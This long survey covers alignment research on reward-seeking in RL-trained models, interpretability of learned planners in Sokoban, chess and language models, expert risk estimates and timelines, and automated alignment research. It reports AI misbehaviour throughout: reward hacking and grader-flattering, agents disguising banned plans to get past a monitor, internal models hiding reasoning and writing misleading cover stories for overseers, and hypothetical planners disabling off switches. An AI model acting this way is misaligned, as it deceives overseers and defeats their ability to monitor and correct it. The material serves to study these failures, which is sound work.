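Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to flatter. The average gap was 86 points for a version that the non-profit Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, compared with 33 for the original model.

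It is unclear how far the finding extends to other models. The pseudonymous researcher vigji tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

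### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers one explanation. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

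As a simplified example, suppose training has 10,000 steps, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 1,000 steps, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader rewards, can earn it in all 10,000. If developers spread the same steps over 1,000 kinds of task, each trick can earn reward in at most ten steps, but reward-seeking can still earn it in all 10,000.

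*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety in training can make it dominate. The variety required follows an approximate power law, so it rises by about the same factor each time the starting frequency falls tenfold.

Varying the training tasks is the usual remedy for a wrong goal. Moving the coin around during training, for example, would teach the game-playing agent to look for the coin. But a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will do well however much the tasks vary, and penalising its bad behaviour may only teach it more about what graders penalise.

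Training can also spread good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undermine them. This behaviour is encouraging, but a model that seeks reward could also score well if it expected graders to reward kindness. Testing these models with opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards would help to distinguish good traits from reward-seeking.

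### Retargeting the search

If engineers could see a learned planner's goal, they might replace it directly. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing this with interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks:

1. Find the network's internal concept of the intended goal, such as "what the user wants".
2. Find the process inside the network that searches for plans.
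3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

The proposal assumes that the network has concepts close enough to people's, and that its search can accept different goals. If both assumptions hold, engineers could fix inner misalignment without knowing how it arose, though they would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth thought the method too fragile for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected engineers to repeat the procedure throughout training, before a misaligned planner became strong enough to cause trouble.

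Finding the right concept runs into the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If engineers mistakenly picked the network's concept of what people would believe about the grid, the planner would aim to make the grid look healthy.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted the assumption about search. A network relies on heuristics, which are shortcuts for deciding which plans to consider. If it compares only ten plans, most of the intelligence is in how it came up with those ten. Heuristics developed for one goal may be useless for another. A second critic gave the example of changing the chess engine Stockfish to maximise its number of pawns instead of its chance of winning. The search procedure could stay the same, but Stockfish's tables of won and lost endgames would be useless.

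Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. For example, a program finding its way through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination as a rough guide. On the grid, an estimate of how long each repair takes would help a planner whether its goal is to minimise outages or to protect hospitals. People similarly switch goals when they change jobs, without having to relearn how to think.

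The disagreement narrowed when Wentworth described a search that calls itself to solve smaller problems. Engineers would change only the outermost goal, and the search would still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could work like this and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in that case. He still expected real systems to rely more on habits tuned to their training.

A retargeted planner could also be less effective than one that kept the goal it was trained on, which would matter if the two competed. One participant answered that moderate inefficiency would be acceptable if engineers could retarget every relevant system. Retargeting every system requires far more coordination than retargeting one.

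### The plan inside a Sokoban network

The best-understood learned planner is a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a built-in search procedure or world model.

It nevertheless behaved as if it planned. Giving it extra time to process the first position raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined such a network with probes, simple classifiers used to look for information in a network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction of the next push far better than similar classifiers given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.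 The network revised these routes before acting, and Bush and colleagues could steer it by changing them.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. Fifty-nine of these are path channels, most of which each stand for one direction of movement. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, two squares have high numbers in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

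The network builds a plan as follows:

1. It starts short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Its connections extend each piece a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. An obstacle creates a negative number at the end of a path. The same connections carry it back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets another route form.
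4. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This is a form of search, although it is very different from AlphaZero's tree search. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing the information that selected channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute some of the information from the current board. Erasing this memory in all 59 path channels cut the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased it in 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the rate by 41.3 per cent.

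They then edited the channels to make the network choose a different move. The scores show how often this worked.

| What the experimenters edited | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| Next move, combined over the whole board | 99.7 |
| Next move, stored at the player's square | 98.9 |
| Planned box and player movements | 88.1 |
| Planned box movements only | 86.3 |
| Planned player movements only | 53.2 |
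| Box movements, using a probe | 82.5 |
| Player movements, using a probe | 20.7 |

The first two scores are the highest but are the weakest evidence of planning, because those channels hold only the next move. The 86.3 per cent score for box movements is better evidence that the network acts on its stored plan. The score for player movements is lower partly because those movements matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

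Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers improve the network, which had trained only on boards ten squares wide. When they made the extending connections 1.4 times stronger, the network could plan longer routes and solved a puzzle on a board 40 squares wide.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist, and that their Sokoban network is one whose values differ slightly from its reward. Training penalised the network 0.1 points per move, but its path channels don't record how long a route is. The network usually prefers short routes because their two ends meet first. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but the researchers could exploit it to make the network take the longer of two routes.

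However, they changed only the plan and the search, not the goal. Every Sokoban puzzle has the same goal, and the network's connections start paths at the targets automatically. They found nothing like a separate slot where an engineer could write a new goal, such as "push the boxes into the corners". In this network, the search and the heuristics for one goal are largely the same thing, which fits Shah's expectation better than Wentworth's.

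### An attempt to change an agent's goal

In another experiment, researchers looked for a goal they could change inside an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters, so a network might benefit from a search that works for many goals. The agent had about 5 million weights and trained for a billion steps.

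Probes predicted which goal the agent seemed to be pursuing, but similar classifiers given only the game as input predicted it equally well. There was no sign that the agent stored its goal separately. Shifting its activations in the directions the probes had found didn't make it pursue a different goal.

The researcher then trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as hunting cows, and moved some of the changed weights into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, made it perform as well as the retrained copies. But each goal had its own set of weights, and the moved weights seemed to strengthen immediate reactions instead of redirecting a long-range plan. The method also works only for goals that engineers already know how to reward, so it doesn't solve the original problem of lacking such a reward.

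### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. Its policy network suggests moves before any tree search begins. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that this network, running without search, used information about the move the player would make on its next turn after the current one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the result to the seventh move, counting both sides' moves.

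Cruz used activation patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one case into another. The two cases were a chess position and a slightly altered version with a different best move. If replacing the activity on a single square makes the network less likely to find the right move, the network was using information from that square. In many puzzles, the squares where pieces would land on the third and fifth moves affected the choice of the first move. The evidence for the seventh move was weaker.

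The network also considered more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered to one winning line, the network often switched to another, which suggests that it was comparing plans. However, the tests used puzzles with a decisive sequence of moves, and the amount of look-ahead varied greatly with the type of puzzle. The network may look ahead less in quiet positions.

### Planning in language models

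A language model writes one word at a time, but it may choose a later word first and prepare for it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call this planning only if they find an internal representation that both causes the model to write the later word and shapes the words leading up to it.

Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was completing "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that has already selected "accountant" should write "an" next. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the smallest two always wrote "a". Switching off the features that represented the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed the task.

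To test planning more than two words ahead, Hanna and Ameisen asked the models to finish rhyming couplets. The larger models often stored the required rhyme early, and changing the stored rhyme could change the final word. But the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had. An earlier study found more planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented "rabbit" internally before it began the line ending in that word.

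A model does not always use the information that a probe can read from it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest models of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. Replacing that activity with activity from a different couplet changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, and at most 63 per cent of the time. The other models kept drawing on the earlier word they had to rhyme with. In Gemma, five attention heads, the components that move information between words, carried most of the information about the rhyme.

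Models that write out their reasoning also seem to plan only a short way ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer at each point in its reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, and was then right more than 90 per cent of the time. On easier questions, the probes found an early hint of the answer, but not a precise plan.

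This is fairly good news for an overseer, because people can read much of a model's plan if it has to write down its steps to solve a hard problem. But they may still miss the goal behind the plan. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of their written reasoning but acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 per cent of cases.

### The distance to a frontier model

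None of these studies identifies the overall goal of a frontier model. The Sokoban researchers could not interpret 21 of their network's 96 channels, even though they knew the game's rules and the network's goal. With a frontier model, researchers would have to discover the goal as well as the mechanism.

The tools also become harder to use as models grow. Hanna and Ameisen relied on transcoders, extra networks that translate a model's activity into features people can label. Few exist for large open models. AI companies can build them for their own systems, but even then, a goal that influences thousands of actions is much harder to recognise than a feature for "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broad action, such as refusing a request, and tracing its causes, which they note researchers have rarely tried.

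A more basic problem for retargeting is that the Qwen models used different mechanisms to plan for "an accountant" and for a rhyme, so there was no single search to redirect. Larger models may develop a more general search, especially since reinforcement learning penalizes bad planning. Such a search would make Wentworth's method more practical, but also make a wrong goal more dangerous.

Developers can already look for specific warning signs inside frontier models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning and detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of the episodes it sampled. Engineers could use such a monitor to decide when to investigate, but they can't use it to determine what the model would do if it believed the grader was gone.

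## How close researchers think the field is

Nobody has shown that any of the methods described so far would keep a superhuman planner safe. Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining work is and how long they have to do it, and many now expect AI to do much of it.

### How hard the remaining work is

Hubinger (2025) argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are fairly well aligned, but that developers have not yet met the hard part of alignment. The essay, adapted from a document for staff at Anthropic, uses a scale by the researcher Chris Olah that compares the difficulty of alignment to building the steam engine, flying to the Moon, and settling P versus NP, a computer science question unsolved for half a century. If developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can see, Hubinger considers the problem comparable to building the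 steam engine and expects them to solve it. Hubinger thinks alignment could easily be as hard as the Moon landing, but doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP.

The main reason for this caution is that people can still check what models do. They can usually understand the record of a model's work, and the misaligned models found by late 2025 tended to write down their bad reasons. Engineers can correct a grid agent that explains in plain words why it is loosening a threshold. Experience with such models is weak evidence about a planner whose work engineers can't follow.

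In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance that each of three sources of misalignment would prove catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024, per cent | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone | 5–10 | 1–5 per cent |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful persona, or character | 10–15 | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks produces an agent with its own goals | 20–25 | Still the greatest concern, and barely encountered |

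The first estimate fell because models trained only to predict text have remained predictors as they grew, which also supports a premise of Scientist AI. The last row describes a learned planner. Enough training on tasks such as running a business for a year, which reward an agent for gathering money and influence, could produce a planner with long-term goals and so a motive for deceptive alignment. The planner would then earn full reward for behaving well, whatever its goals were, so training would no longer correct those goals. Developers had done little of this training by November 2025, but Hubinger thought they were heading towards it.

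A comment under *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues for optimism because language models start out mostly benign, and reinforcement learning would have to select very strongly for bad traits to change this, probably more strongly than it ever will. It also disputes the claim that the hard parts of alignment remain untested, saying that today's AI has already shown that an intelligent system need not be a ruthless optimiser.

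Hubinger expects a more capable model to imitate science-fiction villains less and to act more as it thinks a real superintelligence would, which could hide its aims better. Optimists reply that the training data contain no writing by a superintelligence, so the model's guess would be incoherent and its misbehaviour would probably be easy to spot.

Some later evidence counts against the optimist's view. Højmark and colleagues tested o3 and showed that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. But the run they studied included no safety training, and a model that seeks its grader's approval is still far from one that seeks power.

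MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) takes the most pessimistic view. If researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, MIRI expects human extinction. Its argument has four steps:

1. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. In Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
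3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

Researchers disagree mostly about the third step. Hubinger takes the same danger seriously, but put the chance of it arising through long tasks at no more than one in four.

Paul Christiano's view in November 2026 lies between these. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The odds that at least one approach works could still be better than even, since three independent approaches with a 30 per cent chance each would give a 66 per cent chance overall. But the existing approaches are not independent. For example, MONA and debate both fail if the overseer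 can't recognise a bad plan even with help.

### How much time there is

A researcher can think alignment is fairly easy and still expect the field to run out of time. In the same interview, Christiano estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go ahead at full speed.

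These figures combine a view about when superintelligence will arrive with a view about how hard it will be to make safe. If only a superintelligence could take over, dividing a takeover risk above 10 per cent by a one-in-three chance of superintelligence gives a more than 30 per cent chance that superintelligence, if it arrived, would lead to a takeover within the year. MIRI, which expects disaster by default, is still more pessimistic, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from the 10 per cent figure alone.

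MIRI is less definite about timing than Christiano. In a text it last updated in December 2025, it did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Its forecast of extinction depends on the methods developers use, so a delay would help only if researchers used the time to find better methods.

Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, has also become more urgent in public. In September 2026, Hubinger warned that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The warning is about pace, so it doesn't imply that the problem is harder than it looked a year earlier.

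Google DeepMind's plan from 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, states its assumptions openly:

- Developers will keep using roughly the present methods of machine learning.
- AI will not stop at human ability.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could be by 2030.
- AI that does AI research could make progress accelerate.
- For a given increase in computing power and research effort, AI will improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps.

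The plan depends most on smooth improvement. If abilities grow in small steps, developers can find and fix a weakness in one system before they build a much stronger one. But the assumption is that improvement is smooth relative to investment, not time, and the fourth assumption allows many steps to happen quickly. If a model can handle tasks that take a person one day and its time horizon doubles every four months, it will handle eight-day tasks a year later. Developers could pass through every intermediate level and still have only weeks to learn from each. MIRI and DeepMind agree that AI will surpass human ability, but differ more over whether developers can correct their mistakes along the way.

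### Having AI do the alignment research

If people are too slow, AI might do the alignment research instead. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls this the AI companies' main alignment strategy. Christiano also hopes AI will find a solution that people haven't found.

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith argued for first building an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. This can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, because anyone who could build a safe superintelligence could also build this AI. It may be much easier. Thousands of copies of the AI could then work on the rest of the alignment problem.

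The most extensive test so far concerned failures that benchmarks can measure. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure:

1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and proposed a training method.
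2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitor checked its code.
3. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared the results before trying again, for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

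share = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another. With two benchmarks, for example, shares of 40 and 10 per cent give a mean of 20 per cent, but shares of 40 and 0 per cent give zero.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

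Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of its lead was luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so companies can afford to run many of them.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The comparison is biased in Sonnet 5's favour because it was optimising for that audit, but the result is some evidence that a weaker model can help align a stronger one.

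A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the final methods relied on cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Judging research instead of doing it

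A researcher must also decide which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgment with 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

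The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 times in 100, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

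The human figure of 77 per cent is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues calculated it from scores that might come from a different person for each proposal. When they counted only pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent, but just 50 pairs qualified. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions.

A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might change both scores. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Still, the test shows that a model can be excellent at running experiments without sharing experts' judgement about which ones are worth running.

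### Why success on measurable failures may not carry over

Suppose an agent reduces how often grid planners loosen safety thresholds in 1,000 simulated cases. Anyone can check that result, and Carlsmith calls this kind of work empirical. Judging whether those cases predict what the planner would do on a real grid, when it could disable its own off switch, is the kind of work he calls conceptual. People have a good record of judging ordinary science, where experiments expose mistakes. In conceptual research they often have little to rely on besides thinking about the argument, and alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good.

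*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) counts choosing what to measure as conceptual work, although researchers usually treat it as part of running experiments. On this view, people did much of the conceptual work in the study by Chen and colleagues before the agents started, when they defined ten failures and chose benchmarks for them. The essay adds that developers might be better at designing good training than at measuring alignment. Agents that optimized hard for the best available measure could then produce worse systems than developers who followed their own judgement, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

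*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong verdict that the next system is safe, even if they are honest and don't sabotage their work. Training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it.

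Evidence from several safety tests is also hard to combine, because the tests may share a flaw. Suppose each of five tests has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous planner. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. But suppose all five rely on the assumption that the planner can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it can. The risk that every test fails is then about 2 per cent, which is roughly 2,000 times higher. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share such an assumption because they share their training.

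Other sciences recover from shared errors because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. An alignment team, however, might discover its mistake only after releasing the planner.

The case for expecting success to carry over is still serious. Carlsmith points out that much of what makes conceptual work hard to judge can be studied by experiment. AI researchers could run huge numbers of tests on debate, on ways to detect scheming, and on how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on hard ones. Better methods of this kind would help people decide which conceptual work to trust. Companies that want to automate other sciences also need to judge work they can't easily check, so alignment researchers may benefit from their work.

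Some skills beyond raw execution have already improved quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments on a given problem and interpret the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. This measure of skill has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

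But Sherburn gave the models a problem and a target score, which conceptual research lacks. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave them neither. It asked models to propose research using only the literature available in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people in their broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. This test is also imperfect, because new work can be good without resembling what people would have done. Together with TASTE, *IdeaTaste* suggests that models are gaining skill in experiments faster than judgement about research.

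The order in which these abilities arrive therefore matters. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating conceptual research well would more or less solve the problem, whereas automating experiments would mainly keep systems safe enough to allow time for that research. Hubinger supports automation but wants people to keep working on the hard parts too. Otherwise they would not know what to ask the AI or how to judge its answers, and in a race there might be too little time left to start later. An AI that does this research also has to be aligned before anyone can rely on it, which may require solving some of the same problems first.

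### What staff say about unreleased models

Employees of AI companies have seen stronger systems than the public has. In November 2026, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. These models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

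Mills doesn't say how many employees hold each view, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones. The public can't examine the models but can see some of their effects, since unreleased models were behind both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the break-in at Hugging Face.

Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A year earlier, in November 2025, Hubinger had considered the known cases of misalignment easy, partly because the models wrote down their bad reasons. If the sources are right, that advantage is disappearing, and the hard part of the problem may have begun.

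Several employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The same point applies to automated alignment research, because the companies would rely on their strongest models to help establish whether the next ones were safe.
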